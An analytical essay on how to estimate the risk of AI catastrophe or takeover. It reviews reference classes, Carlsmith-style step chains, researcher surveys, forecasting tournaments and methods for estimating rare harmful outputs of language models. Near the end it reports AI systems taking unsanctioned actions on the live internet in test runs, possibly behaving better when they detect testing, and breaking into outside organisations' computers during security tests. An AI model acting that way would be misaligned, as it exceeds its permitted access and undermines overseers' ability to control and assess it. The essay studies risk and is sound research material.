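*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) collects reference classes for the chance that superhuman AGI would cause human extinction. For each class, Freitas-Groff calculated several frequencies and averaged them, giving more weight to those he found more plausible. The table shows his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AGI.

| Reference class | What he measured | Weighted average | Lowest and highest |
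|---|---|---|---|
| Species that met a more capable species | Share that went extinct | 6.7% | 0% and 67% |
| Earlier inventions that could have seemed threatening | Chance that such an invention causes extinction | 3.9% | 0.6% and 6.3% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% | almost 0% and 59% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of 8 billion deaths | 0.07% | 0% and 0.1% |
| Known extinction risks, such as asteroids | Chance of extinction | 0.005% | 0% and 0.06% |

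(For species, the detailed part of his report gives 8.2% instead of 6.7%.)

Different ways of combining the classes gave him priors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 for extinction by 2070, so the highest is more than 1,000 times the lowest. The arithmetic mean across the classes was about 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives small values much more influence, was about 0.03%.

Freitas-Groff gave most weight to the species class, because people often compare humanity's position after AGI with that of animals after humans evolved. About half of all species of large land animals died out after humans reached their habitats, so the estimate is 50% if humans are the only relevant example of a more capable species. But other great apes are also intelligent, and as far as he knew, none had driven another species to extinction. Averaging over the eight species of great ape gives 6.25%, and averaging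 over about 450 species of primate gives 0.11%. The estimate thus depends on how intelligent a species has to be to count, which can't be determined from the fossil record.

He also had to convert these extinctions, which took thousands of years, into a risk for AGI's first fifty years. The figures based on humans would fall to about zero if AGI changed the world at the pace of a biological species, but would apply in full if its pace depended on how much computation it performed. He gave weight to both assumptions.

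The known extinction risks include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. Bioterrorism has the highest estimate, about 1 in 90,000 per year, which is extrapolated from the death tolls of past attacks. Freitas-Groff thought this class probably understated the danger from AGI, because killing every human by accident is very difficult, while an AGI could pursue that goal deliberately. He acknowledged that the class could also overstate the danger, because the evidence that a large asteroid could cause extinction is stronger than the evidence that AGI could.

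He found existing AI systems the least informative class, followed by consumer products. The result for products depends on what counts as a serious defect. Manufacturers recall 59% of car models within 50 years, but only 0.02% of meat by weight. For existing AI systems, he fitted statistical distributions to the deaths in a database of incidents and extrapolated to 8 billion deaths. Some distributions gave a chance of zero and others up to about 1 in 10,000 per year, but none passed a goodness-of-fit test.

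He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI would come to control, using classes such as the share of land that humans use and the share of the economy that governments and companies control. These priors ranged from 5% to 60%. He expected the risk of existential catastrophe to lie between the figures for extinction and those for control.

### Inventions without an extinction

The class of earlier inventions contains no extinctions. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and counted those for which he could construct a story about how they would endanger humanity. He then applied the Jeffreys prior, Beta(1/2, 1/2), so after n harmless inventions the chance of extinction from the next one is

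0.5/(1 + n) = 1/(2 + 2n)

He counted in three ways, and his fifty-year figures imply that n is about 7, 9 or 81. He counted broad categories of invention to get 9 and individual inventions to get 81. The table compares his prior with others an analyst could have used.

| Prior | After 9 categories | After 81 inventions |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 9.1% | 1.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2, 1/2) | 5.0% | 0.61% |
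| Neutral, Beta(1/3, 1/3) | 3.4% | 0.41% |
| Log-uniform above one in a million | 0.91% | 0.14% |
| Haldane's, with half the weight on impossibility | 0.83% | 0.015% |

The same history supports any figure from 9.1% to 0.015%, depending on the prior and on how finely the analyst divides the inventions. For example, counting atomic and hydrogen bombs separately adds a trial with no catastrophe, which lowers the estimate even though there is no new evidence.

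Nine trials also rule out very little. Freitas-Groff calculated that if the risk per category were as high as 40%, there would still be a 1-in-100 chance of a record of nine without an extinction. His prior starts from even odds of extinction and ignores other evidence, such as humanity's long survival, so he suggested treating the resulting estimate as an upper bound. The 3.9% in his summary therefore comes mostly from the Jeffreys prior and the small sample.

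### Chains of conditional steps

Another method divides the path to catastrophe into steps, estimates the probability of each step given the earlier ones, and multiplies these probabilities. Joe Carlsmith's six-step model, published in 2021, gave a probability of about 5% for an AI catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to about 10%.

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-making body, adapts Carlsmith's model to estimate the probability that AGI, if someone builds it, would escape control and cause a catastrophe. Its author surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert.

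| Step, given the ones before it | Average answer |
|---|---|
| People have strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% |
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI that still looks attractive to use | 72.8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI encounters situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% |
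| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |

Multiplying the averages gives 18.7%. When the survey asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%.

The averages hide large disagreements about individual steps. To account for these disagreements, the essay picks one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplies the six answers and repeats this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean was 1.6%. But about 5% were 50% or higher, and the arithmetic mean was still about 15%. The essay concludes that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. That conclusion doesn't hold when the method is applied only to the self-described experts' answers, or to adjusted figures from Carlsmith and his reviewers, because only about 35% to 40% of those results were below 3%.

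Low results are common because one low answer makes the whole product small. If five steps each have a probability of 90% and the sixth has 2%, the product is about 1%, and the other answers can't offset the low one because none can exceed 100%.

### The median and the mean

A smaller example shows what the low results mean for a decision. Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 10%, 50% or 90%. There are nine equally likely combinations, with these overall risks:

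1%, 5%, 5%, 9%, 9%, 25%, 45%, 45%, 81%

The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%. Multiplying the average probabilities of the two steps, 50% × 50%, also gives 25%. If the steps are independent, replacing single values with distributions shows the spread around the mean but doesn't change the mean itself.

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a $15 billion safeguard would prevent it. Someone who used the median would expect to lose $9 billion without the safeguard and would decline to buy it. But over nine such decisions, one for each combination, never buying the safeguard would lead to an average of 2.25 catastrophes and $225 billion in losses, while always buying it would cost $135 billion. The mean is the right number for this decision, just as the posterior mean was the right estimate of the false-positive rate for a single patient.

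The spread matters if the buyer can do research before deciding. If she learned which combination was true, she would buy the safeguard only in the four cases with a risk of 25% or more. That would cost $60 billion, and the expected losses in the other five cases would be $29 billion. The total of $89 billion is $46 billion less than the cost of buying in all nine cases, so the research would be worth up to a ninth of that difference, or about $5 billion, per decision.

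The recommendations of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* are consistent with this. The essay calls for more research into whether the risk is high or low, and says that most safety measures that were worthwhile before remain so. It also notes that even 1.6% is not very low for a catastrophe on this scale. Someone asked to donate bone marrow would think hard about a 1.6% chance of dying. A funder who accepts the survey answers should still use a figure of around 15% in a cost–benefit calculation.

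There are also reasons to doubt the 15%. The simulation treats the steps as independent and, according to the essay, breaks down if they are not. If the two steps in the small example always have the same probability, the possible risks are 1%, 25% and 81%, which raises the median to 25% and the mean to 36%. The simulation also treats disagreement among 42 people as a measure of uncertainty about the world, although they could all share the same mistake.

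The model also covers only one AGI. If each new system independently had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of 20 systems did so would be 33%.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Most numbers in public debate come from asking people for an overall probability. AI Impacts, a research organisation, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that respondents to the 2023 survey gave a median probability of 5%, and a mean of 16.2%, that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

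The next survey took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that the median had doubled to 10%, while the mean had risen only to 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. A slightly smaller share would have put the median below 10%, so the doubling makes the change look larger than it was.

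Only about 10% of the invited researchers replied, and they may be more or less worried than those who did not. Selection can have a large effect on estimates. The audience at a public event about AI risk at Harvard gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a similar question. Wording also affects the answers. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave a median date of 2042 when asked when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when every occupation would be automated.

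Forecasting websites give lower figures. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that Metaculus users in March 2026 put the chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points.

In 2026, some prominent researchers gave much higher estimates for a much shorter period. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that 10% did not seem unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. According to International Business Times' summary, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that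 everyone will die if companies build superhuman AI with present methods.

### The forecasting tournament

*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a 2022 tournament in which 89 experts and 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records of prediction) spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other, whereas survey respondents usually give a number without having to defend it. The organisers rewarded participants for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts.

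The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call it the best-executed exercise of its kind but reject using its results in policy. The table shows the estimates they report for human extinction from AI by 2100.

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
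| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. Few people changed their minds, even though they had a financial incentive to persuade each other.

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the tournament, brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why they disagreed. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence that is about 200 times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not.

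Many of the disagreements came from general worldviews that had little to do with AI. Some were about timing. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), even some sceptics thought there was a real chance of a catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who expects slow change can therefore give a very low probability of catastrophe by 2100 without thinking advanced AI is safe.

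Field (2025) surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that those least familiar with AI safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments may persuade people who study them, or people who are already worried may be more likely to study them, so the result doesn't show which group is better informed about the risk itself.

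The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* analyses the tournament's short-term questions whose outcomes were known by 2025, 38 out of 172. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across four such AI measures, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

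These results are a reason to trust the superforecasters less about the speed of AI progress. They provide much less evidence about whether a capable system would kill everyone, which is a separate step in the argument. Both groups expected too much progress in other fields, such as capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that assumed no change. People whose short-term forecasts were accurate did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of long-term risk than the others.

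### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should ignore all these estimates, though they don't object to forecasting as research. They hold that a state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so a forecaster whose estimate supports a restriction must be able to justify that estimate. They consider three possible justifications and reject all three.

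The most common basis for estimating a probability is past frequency. Car insurers have records of many similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which records they use. For extinction from AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these provides information about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

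Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge that the lack of a reference class is "a matter of degree, not kind", since no event has a uniquely correct class. This weakens the premise, because a poor reference class still provides some evidence, though weak, and the appropriate response is a wide range. Freitas-Groff found such a range, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. An analyst who accepts his classes could use it to question a claim that the risk is one in a billion or that catastrophe is nearly certain. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a range this wide cannot justify a costly law.

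A reliable theory could take the place of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. They also use data from nuclear tests to help estimate how large an impact must be to darken the sky and destroy agriculture. There is no comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Estimates of the computing power that AGI needs rely on rough comparisons with the brain, and they don't cover loss of control.

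Carlsmith's chain of steps doesn't fill this gap, because the probability of each step is still a judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* divides the risk into four steps and has the same problem. It reports finding no historical precedents, close analogies or expert estimates for setting their probabilities. A chain does at least show where people disagree. In the survey for *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, the self-described experts gave a higher overall risk mainly because they thought it harder to stop an AGI already gaining power. Their average probability for that step was 76%, compared with 57% for all respondents.

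That leaves the forecaster's track record, since we might trust someone who has often been right even if she can't explain her number. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections may not carry over to extinction from AI. Nobody can score the forecast itself either, because nobody would be alive to do so if extinction occurred. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, made a related objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, saying that scientific claims, unlike religious arguments, must be possible to prove or disprove.

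### A hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a very long track record may not reveal that someone exaggerates small risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other does too, except that she reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. How many forecasts would we need to be 95% sure that the first forecaster gets the better score?

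Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened. Let ε be the 1% floor. Only a fraction ε of events have probabilities below the floor, and on those events the accurate forecaster's average advantage is roughly proportional to ε. Her average advantage over all events is therefore roughly proportional to ε², or about 1 in 10,000.

Chance affects the scores far more than this. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). For that deviation to be much smaller than ε², N must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, N must be on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

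The hundred million depends on an assumption that the two people forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, their scores are identical whenever the true probability is at least 1%, so most of the luck cancels out. The accurate forecaster's average advantage is then about ε²/4 per forecast, and the variance of the difference between their scores is also about ε²/4. To be 95% sure that she comes out ahead, we need

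N ≈ 1.645² × 4/ε²

which is roughly 100,000 forecasts. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%, roughly 1,000 would be enough.

We could also check the exaggerator without comparing her to a rival. If she gives each of 300 unrelated events a 1% chance, she should expect about three of them to happen. By her own figures, there is only a 5% chance that none will. An organisation that asked many questions about rare events could therefore detect large exaggerations of small risks.

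The tournament had only 172 questions, far too few for a test of this kind. A more serious problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to AI, and asking more questions about other subjects wouldn't settle whether it does.

### Whether the estimates are too high

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect published estimates are too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Within the AI safety community, a high estimate can also signal commitment.

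Narayanan and Kapoor argue that scoring rules add to the problem. Under logarithmic scoring, a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so if she is unsure, she has a reason to choose the higher end of her range. Strictly, as they acknowledge in a note, she gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her distribution. They suggest that the median may be closer to what we ordinarily mean by her belief. When small values are spread over several powers of ten, the mean can be far above the median. But the mean is also the right number for a cost–benefit decision, as the safeguard example showed, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

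The tournament's early results provide some evidence against a general bias towards alarm. Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who gave extinction lower odds, underestimated it more. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that if we trust either group, it should be the superforecasters, because earlier research had found that trained forecasters did better than subject experts. But the two groups were similarly accurate in this tournament, which weakens the case for that advice.

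### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. They also say restrictions are likely to increase the risk. A reader of the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or harmful, and that a good policy should also work well if the risk is high.

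Another reply is that a government has to make a choice with or without an estimate. Suppose it is willing to spend up to $10 million to prevent one expected death, and a proposed restriction would cost $10 trillion. The restriction would have to prevent at least a million expected deaths to be worth its cost. With 8 billion people alive, it would have to lower the chance of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000.

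If the restriction removed a tenth of the risk, it would be worthwhile at any risk of 0.125% or more. Both medians from the tournament are above this threshold, and the sceptical group's 0.12% is just below it. If the restriction removed only a hundredth of the risk, the threshold would be 1.25%, which is between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3%. A government that rejects the restriction on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if the risk is below the threshold, even if it never states an estimate.

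This calculation also requires an estimate of how much the restriction would reduce the risk, which none of the surveys provides. Another reader of the essay pointed out that the risk without any safety measures is unclear, because companies already try to make their products controllable so they can sell them. If the government counts everyone who might live in the future, the loss becomes so large that almost any probability would justify almost any cost. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

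Their case against restrictions depends on placing the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. For that reason, they examine why estimates might be too high but not why they might be too low. Someone who thinks the burden should fall on companies whose products may endanger everyone could accept that there is no reference class, theory or useful track record, and still support restrictions.

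## What AI tests and incidents add to the prior

Estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI differ so much that even weak evidence about present systems would be useful. Developers and governments now test these systems regularly, and in 2026 some systems caused real incidents. A test can measure the rate of a fairly common behaviour well enough to make the prior unimportant, but it provides much less evidence about harms that never appear during testing.

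### Thirty-one results

*Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small program that predicts how often an AI system will succeed on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. The program starts from a Beta prior with mean m, worth two trials, so after s successes in n tasks it predicts (2m + s)/(2 + n). After 31 results, the prior's weight is 2/33, or 6.1%, so changing m from 10% to 90% moves the prediction by only 4.8 percentage points. Ergun and colleagues estimated m from 17.7 million public test responses, but on their development data that estimate did slightly worse overall than setting m to 50%, which gives the uniform prior. A prior worth 32 trials did clearly worse.

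In some of these benchmarks, a success is an attack that gets the system to misbehave, so the same formula can estimate a rate of harm. The table shows the formula's estimates after 31 attacks.

| Prior mean | 10 attacks succeed | No attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33.3% | 1 in 33 |
| 1% | 30.4% | 1 in 1,650 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30.3% | 1 in 165,000 |

The prior has the same 6.1% weight in both columns. But when no attack succeeds, the formula reduces to 2m/33, so the estimate is proportional to the prior mean. The highest estimate is therefore 5,000 times the lowest. As with the contrast agent, more failed attacks would not reduce this ratio.

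Ergun and colleagues score their predictions by the average squared error, which barely penalizes overestimating a very low rate of harm. If the true rate is one in a million, a prediction of 1 in 33 adds only 0.0009 to the expected squared error, while the program's average score after 31 results was 0.174. A company whose system answers a billion requests would, by the same mistake, predict 30 million harmful answers instead of 1,000. Ergun and colleagues also warn that an unrepresentative set of tasks remains a problem even as the prior's influence fades.

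### Making a rare output common

Running more tests of the same kind soon becomes too expensive, because finding a one-in-a-billion output would take billions of tests. A test that records only whether harm occurred also discards information about how close the system came to causing it. A language model calculates a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that it could produce next. Researchers who can inspect these scores have evidence about harmful outputs that never appeared in the tests.

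Importance sampling uses such evidence to make the event more frequent in testing, then corrects for the increase. Suppose one request in a million produces a harmful output. If testers choose the dangerous requests 10,000 times as often as users would, about one test in 100 will produce the output. Each occurrence counts as 1/10,000 of an event, which brings the estimate back to one in a million. In general, a request x that produces the event counts as p(x)/q(x) of an event, where p(x) is the request's probability in normal use and q(x) its probability in the test.

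*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tried this on small models with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model random strings, such as hexadecimal digits or English words, and looked at how often a particular token would get the highest score. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and 1 in 100,000, which they had measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion strings. They then gave each method only 65,536 runs to estimate those probabilities. Importance sampling generally did better than an approach that extrapolates from the model's internal state, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

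However, before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton adjusted the raw estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody knows for a real system. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the methods without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no string that triggered the event, so its estimate was zero.

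A model can also produce a rare output by chance in reply to an ordinary request, because it usually chooses each token partly at random. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) estimates this risk by training a copy of the model to produce the event more often. The method samples answers from the copy and weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The paper tests the method on 319 events, mostly the appearance of a particular token, using two models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

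For events in the smaller model with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 10 million, 128 answers from the trained copy were typically enough to put 95% of estimates within a factor of about 15 of the true value. In one group of events rarer than one in 10 million, getting within a factor of ten took about 1,100 answers from the copy, while ordinary sampling would have needed about 92 million. Training each copy took another 38,400 answers, but the method still saved a lot of computation.

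The estimate will be too low if the copy learns only some of the ways in which the event can happen. Suppose a model can reach a harmful answer by two routes, one with a probability of one in 100 million and the other one in a million. If the copy learns only the less likely route, repeated estimates may agree closely and still be about 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the sampled weights cannot show whether a route is missing. The assessor no longer needs a prior on the event's probability, but has to assume that the search has covered the main routes. Covering them was harder for more complex events. The method cut the number of samples by a factor of up to 2,090 when the event required three tokens in a fixed order, but by a factor of at most 196 when the tokens could appear in any order.

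### Dividing a rare event into stages

If nine stages each have a 1 in 10 chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. A few thousand samples per stage are enough to estimate each chance. Parulekar and Liu apply this idea to the benchmark of random strings. They measure how far the target token's score is below the highest score, keep the model's internal states with the smallest gaps, and generate similar ones. They repeat this until the target token has the highest score.

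They generate new states from a probability distribution over the model's internal states, which they fit to ordinary inputs and call a prior. The prior's shape far from the average largely determines the answer. A normal curve puts about one billionth of its weight more than six standard deviations above the mean. A Student's t curve with five degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation puts about 1 part in 3,500 there. A few hundred samples would seldom include a value that extreme, so they would provide little evidence about which curve was right. In Parulekar and Liu's tuning runs, the error measure was typically about five times as high with a normal curve as with a t curve.

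Their estimates were less biased than those of the best earlier method but more scattered, and they traced some severe underestimates to a poor fit at the extremes. Some of the generated states may also correspond to no possible text. Even the benchmark's true values are uncertain for the rarest events, because a one-in-a-billion event should occur only about four times in 4.3 billion strings, which leaves a standard error of 48%.

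*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong et al., 2026) estimates in stages how often users get round a model's safety training. It scores each conversation by how closely the internal state it produces in Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that checks text for unsafe content, resembles the states produced by known successful attacks. When at least one user in 1,000 was an attacker, the estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. But the reference values were uncertain by about 28%, so these tests cannot establish that the method is accurate to within 3%.

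The method assumes that failures occupy a recognisable region of the model's internal state, and a new kind of attack might fall outside it. The assessor must also state what share of users are attackers. If nearly all failures come from attackers, lowering that share from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 cuts the estimate about tenfold. Wang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the estimate is likely to exceed the true probability, under certain conditions. That limit does not prevent the estimate from being too low, which would worry a regulator more.

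### Extrapolating from the sample

Wu and Hilton's rival approach splits the model's internal state into two parts. It pairs the first part from each input with the second part from every input, so 65,536 inputs produce about 4.3 billion combinations. This works if the two parts are independent, but the calculation ensures only that they are uncorrelated. If each part takes an extreme value once in 10,000 inputs, the method puts the chance of both being extreme at one in 100 million, but the two extremes might usually occur together, or never.

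Parulekar and Liu found that this approach overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest events. It still beat their own method when they penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates. A company deciding whether to release a model might prefer an overestimate, but it could also lead the company to spend its safety budget on the wrong problem.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small set of requests to a much larger one. They can measure each request's probability of producing a harmful answer, even when it is tiny. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the small set, assuming that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law as the number of requests grows.

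For example, suppose the worst of 100 requests has a 1 in 100 million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros has halved from eight to four. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the worst of 10,000 will have a 1 in 100 chance and the worst of 100,000 a 1 in 10 chance. A small test in which nothing went wrong can therefore imply that failures are likely after release.

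Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using four versions of Anthropic's Claude models. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and about a third of all forecasts were too low. The forecasts assume that requests after release come from the same distribution as the test requests, which may not hold when users share successful attacks or invent new ones.

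All these methods also need an event that someone can define and recognise in a model's output or internal state. They can estimate how often a model will give a forbidden instruction, but not how often such an instruction would lead to a catastrophe, because that also depends on people, institutions and other machines.

### Ten runs out of 122

Some worrying behaviour is already common enough in tests that its rate can be estimated by ordinary counting. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8.2%. The Jeffreys prior gives an estimate of 10.5/123, or 8.5%, and the uniform prior gives 11/124, or 8.9%. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 95% interval runs from 4.3% to 14.1%, so sampling error matters far more than the choice between these priors.

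A strong prior could still pull the estimate down. Beta(1, 999), whose mean is one such run in 1,000, gives 11/1,122, or about 1%. But under that prior, the probability of seeing ten or more such runs in 122 is less than one in a billion. Anyone who held it should conclude that it was wrong for these tests rather than report the 1%.

The interval treats the runs as independent. If most of the ten came from repeated runs of one task, they would provide less evidence about other tasks than ten cases from different tasks. The larger uncertainty is how far the rate applies outside the test. A task that is hard to finish without going online may provoke more unsanctioned actions than ordinary work. A system might also detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Developers also change their models, so the rate may be out of date once a new version is in use, as with driverless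 cars.

Suppose one analyst thinks ordinary sessions resemble the test runs, and another thinks only 1 session in 1,000 offers a comparable temptation. Using the Jeffreys estimate, the first would expect about 85,000 unsanctioned actions in a million sessions, and the second about 85. The rate under test conditions is known to within a factor of about three, but the two forecasts for ordinary use differ by a factor of 1,000. The analysts therefore need a prior for how well test results predict behavior in ordinary use, which they could improve by comparing past tests with records of such use.

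### From a breach to a catastrophe

In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI systems had broken into the computers of outside organisations during security tests. A first event is strong evidence about the rate of such breaches, but the disclosures do not include an agreed count of trials. Nobody was estimating the risk of a breach for its own sake, and it is harder to judge how much a breach should change someone's belief about catastrophe.

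Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones, but a handful of AI incidents cannot show how much rarer incidents become as they grow more severe. Going from an incident that kills one person to one that kills everybody takes about ten tenfold increases in severity. If each increase makes an incident ten times rarer, there will be about one extinction for every 10 billion deadly incidents. If each makes it only three times rarer, there will be one for every 59,000, and if each makes it twice as rare, one for every 1,000. Breaches that kill nobody cannot be placed on this scale.

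A likelihood ratio avoids the need for such a curve. Let B be the disclosed breaches taken together, and let C be a catastrophe from AI by 2100. Bayes' rule then gives

odds of C after B = odds of C before B × P(B | C) ÷ P(B | no C)

The two probabilities on the right should be those a person would have given before hearing of the breaches. Nobody has measured them, so the figures below only illustrate two views of how breaches and catastrophes are connected.

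On the common-cause view, early breaches and a later catastrophe would both happen because developers cannot reliably keep capable systems within limits. If a catastrophe is coming, early breaches are very likely, say 90%. If developers are going to keep control, they would probably have prevented such breaches too, so the chance is only 30%. Observing early breaches therefore favors catastrophe by a likelihood ratio of 3.

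On the separate-causes view, breaches result from AI systems that are skilled at hacking and from imperfect test environments, both of which would exist whether or not a catastrophe was coming. The probability of seeing breaches might then be 88% if a catastrophe is coming and 80% if it isn't, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

| Belief in catastrophe before the breaches | After, on the common-cause view | After, on the separate-causes view |
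|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.44% |
| 3% | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 43% | 22% |

The starting beliefs roughly span the range between the sceptical and concerned groups in the forecasting studies. Moving someone from 0.4% to 20% would require a likelihood ratio of 62. The ratio can't exceed 1/P(B | no C), so this person would need to have given breaches at most a 1.6% chance of happening in a world that avoids catastrophe. Few people who expected AI systems to become good at hacking could have thought breaches were that unlikely.

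It would also be a mistake to multiply the ratios for each company's disclosure as if the disclosures were independent. Two ratios of 3 would multiply to 9 and raise a 3% belief to 22%. But companies that train similar systems and test them in similar ways are likely to have similar accidents, so once one had disclosed a breach, another disclosure was less surprising on either view.

### How large the update should be

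Supporters of a large update can point out that the companies had strong reasons to prevent these breaches. A break-in exposes them to lawsuits and lost business, and they knew they were testing hacking skills. If they could not contain present systems in an environment they designed themselves, it is reasonable to expect more trouble with more capable systems that have more freedom. Breaches at two companies are also harder to blame on one careless team.

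People who favour a small update can reply that testers ask the system to break into computers during a security test. If they fail to seal off the test, the system may follow that instruction on computers outside it, which is evidence of poor test design more than of a system that resists control. A catastrophe would also require the system to keep and extend its access while people tried to stop it. And breaches may lower the risk by prompting companies and governments to tighten their controls. If such warnings help to prevent catastrophes, they will be more common in worlds where none occurs, which lowers the likelihood ratio and could bring it below 1.

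How much the breaches should change someone's estimate depends on why they thought a catastrophe unlikely. Of the six steps in the survey for *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, the breaches bear most directly on whether a system will get into situations where it has the power to do great damage. Respondents already gave that step an average probability of 85%, so even if the breaches made it certain and changed nothing else, the overall probability would rise only from 18.7% to 22%. Someone who had given the same step 5%, because they trusted developers to keep systems isolated, could see their overall probability rise up to twentyfold. A sceptic who doubted that a system could hold on to power against organised resistance would have much less reason to change their estimate.

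Anyone can check their own likelihood ratio by asking what they would have concluded if no breach had occurred by August 2026. The common-cause view gives breaches probabilities of 90% and 30%, so their absence would have had a ratio of 10% to 70%, or 1/7, and would have lowered a 3% belief to 0.44%. Someone who now raises their estimate from 3% to 8.5% must accept that they would have lowered it that far if there had been no breaches. On the separate-causes view, the absence of breaches would have had a ratio of 12% to 20%, or 0.6, and would have lowered the 3% to 1.8%. That is a larger change than the breaches produce on this view, because a person who expects an event learns more when it fails to happen. A sceptic who would have cited a year without breaches as strong evidence of safety therefore cannot consistently dismiss the breaches as no evidence.
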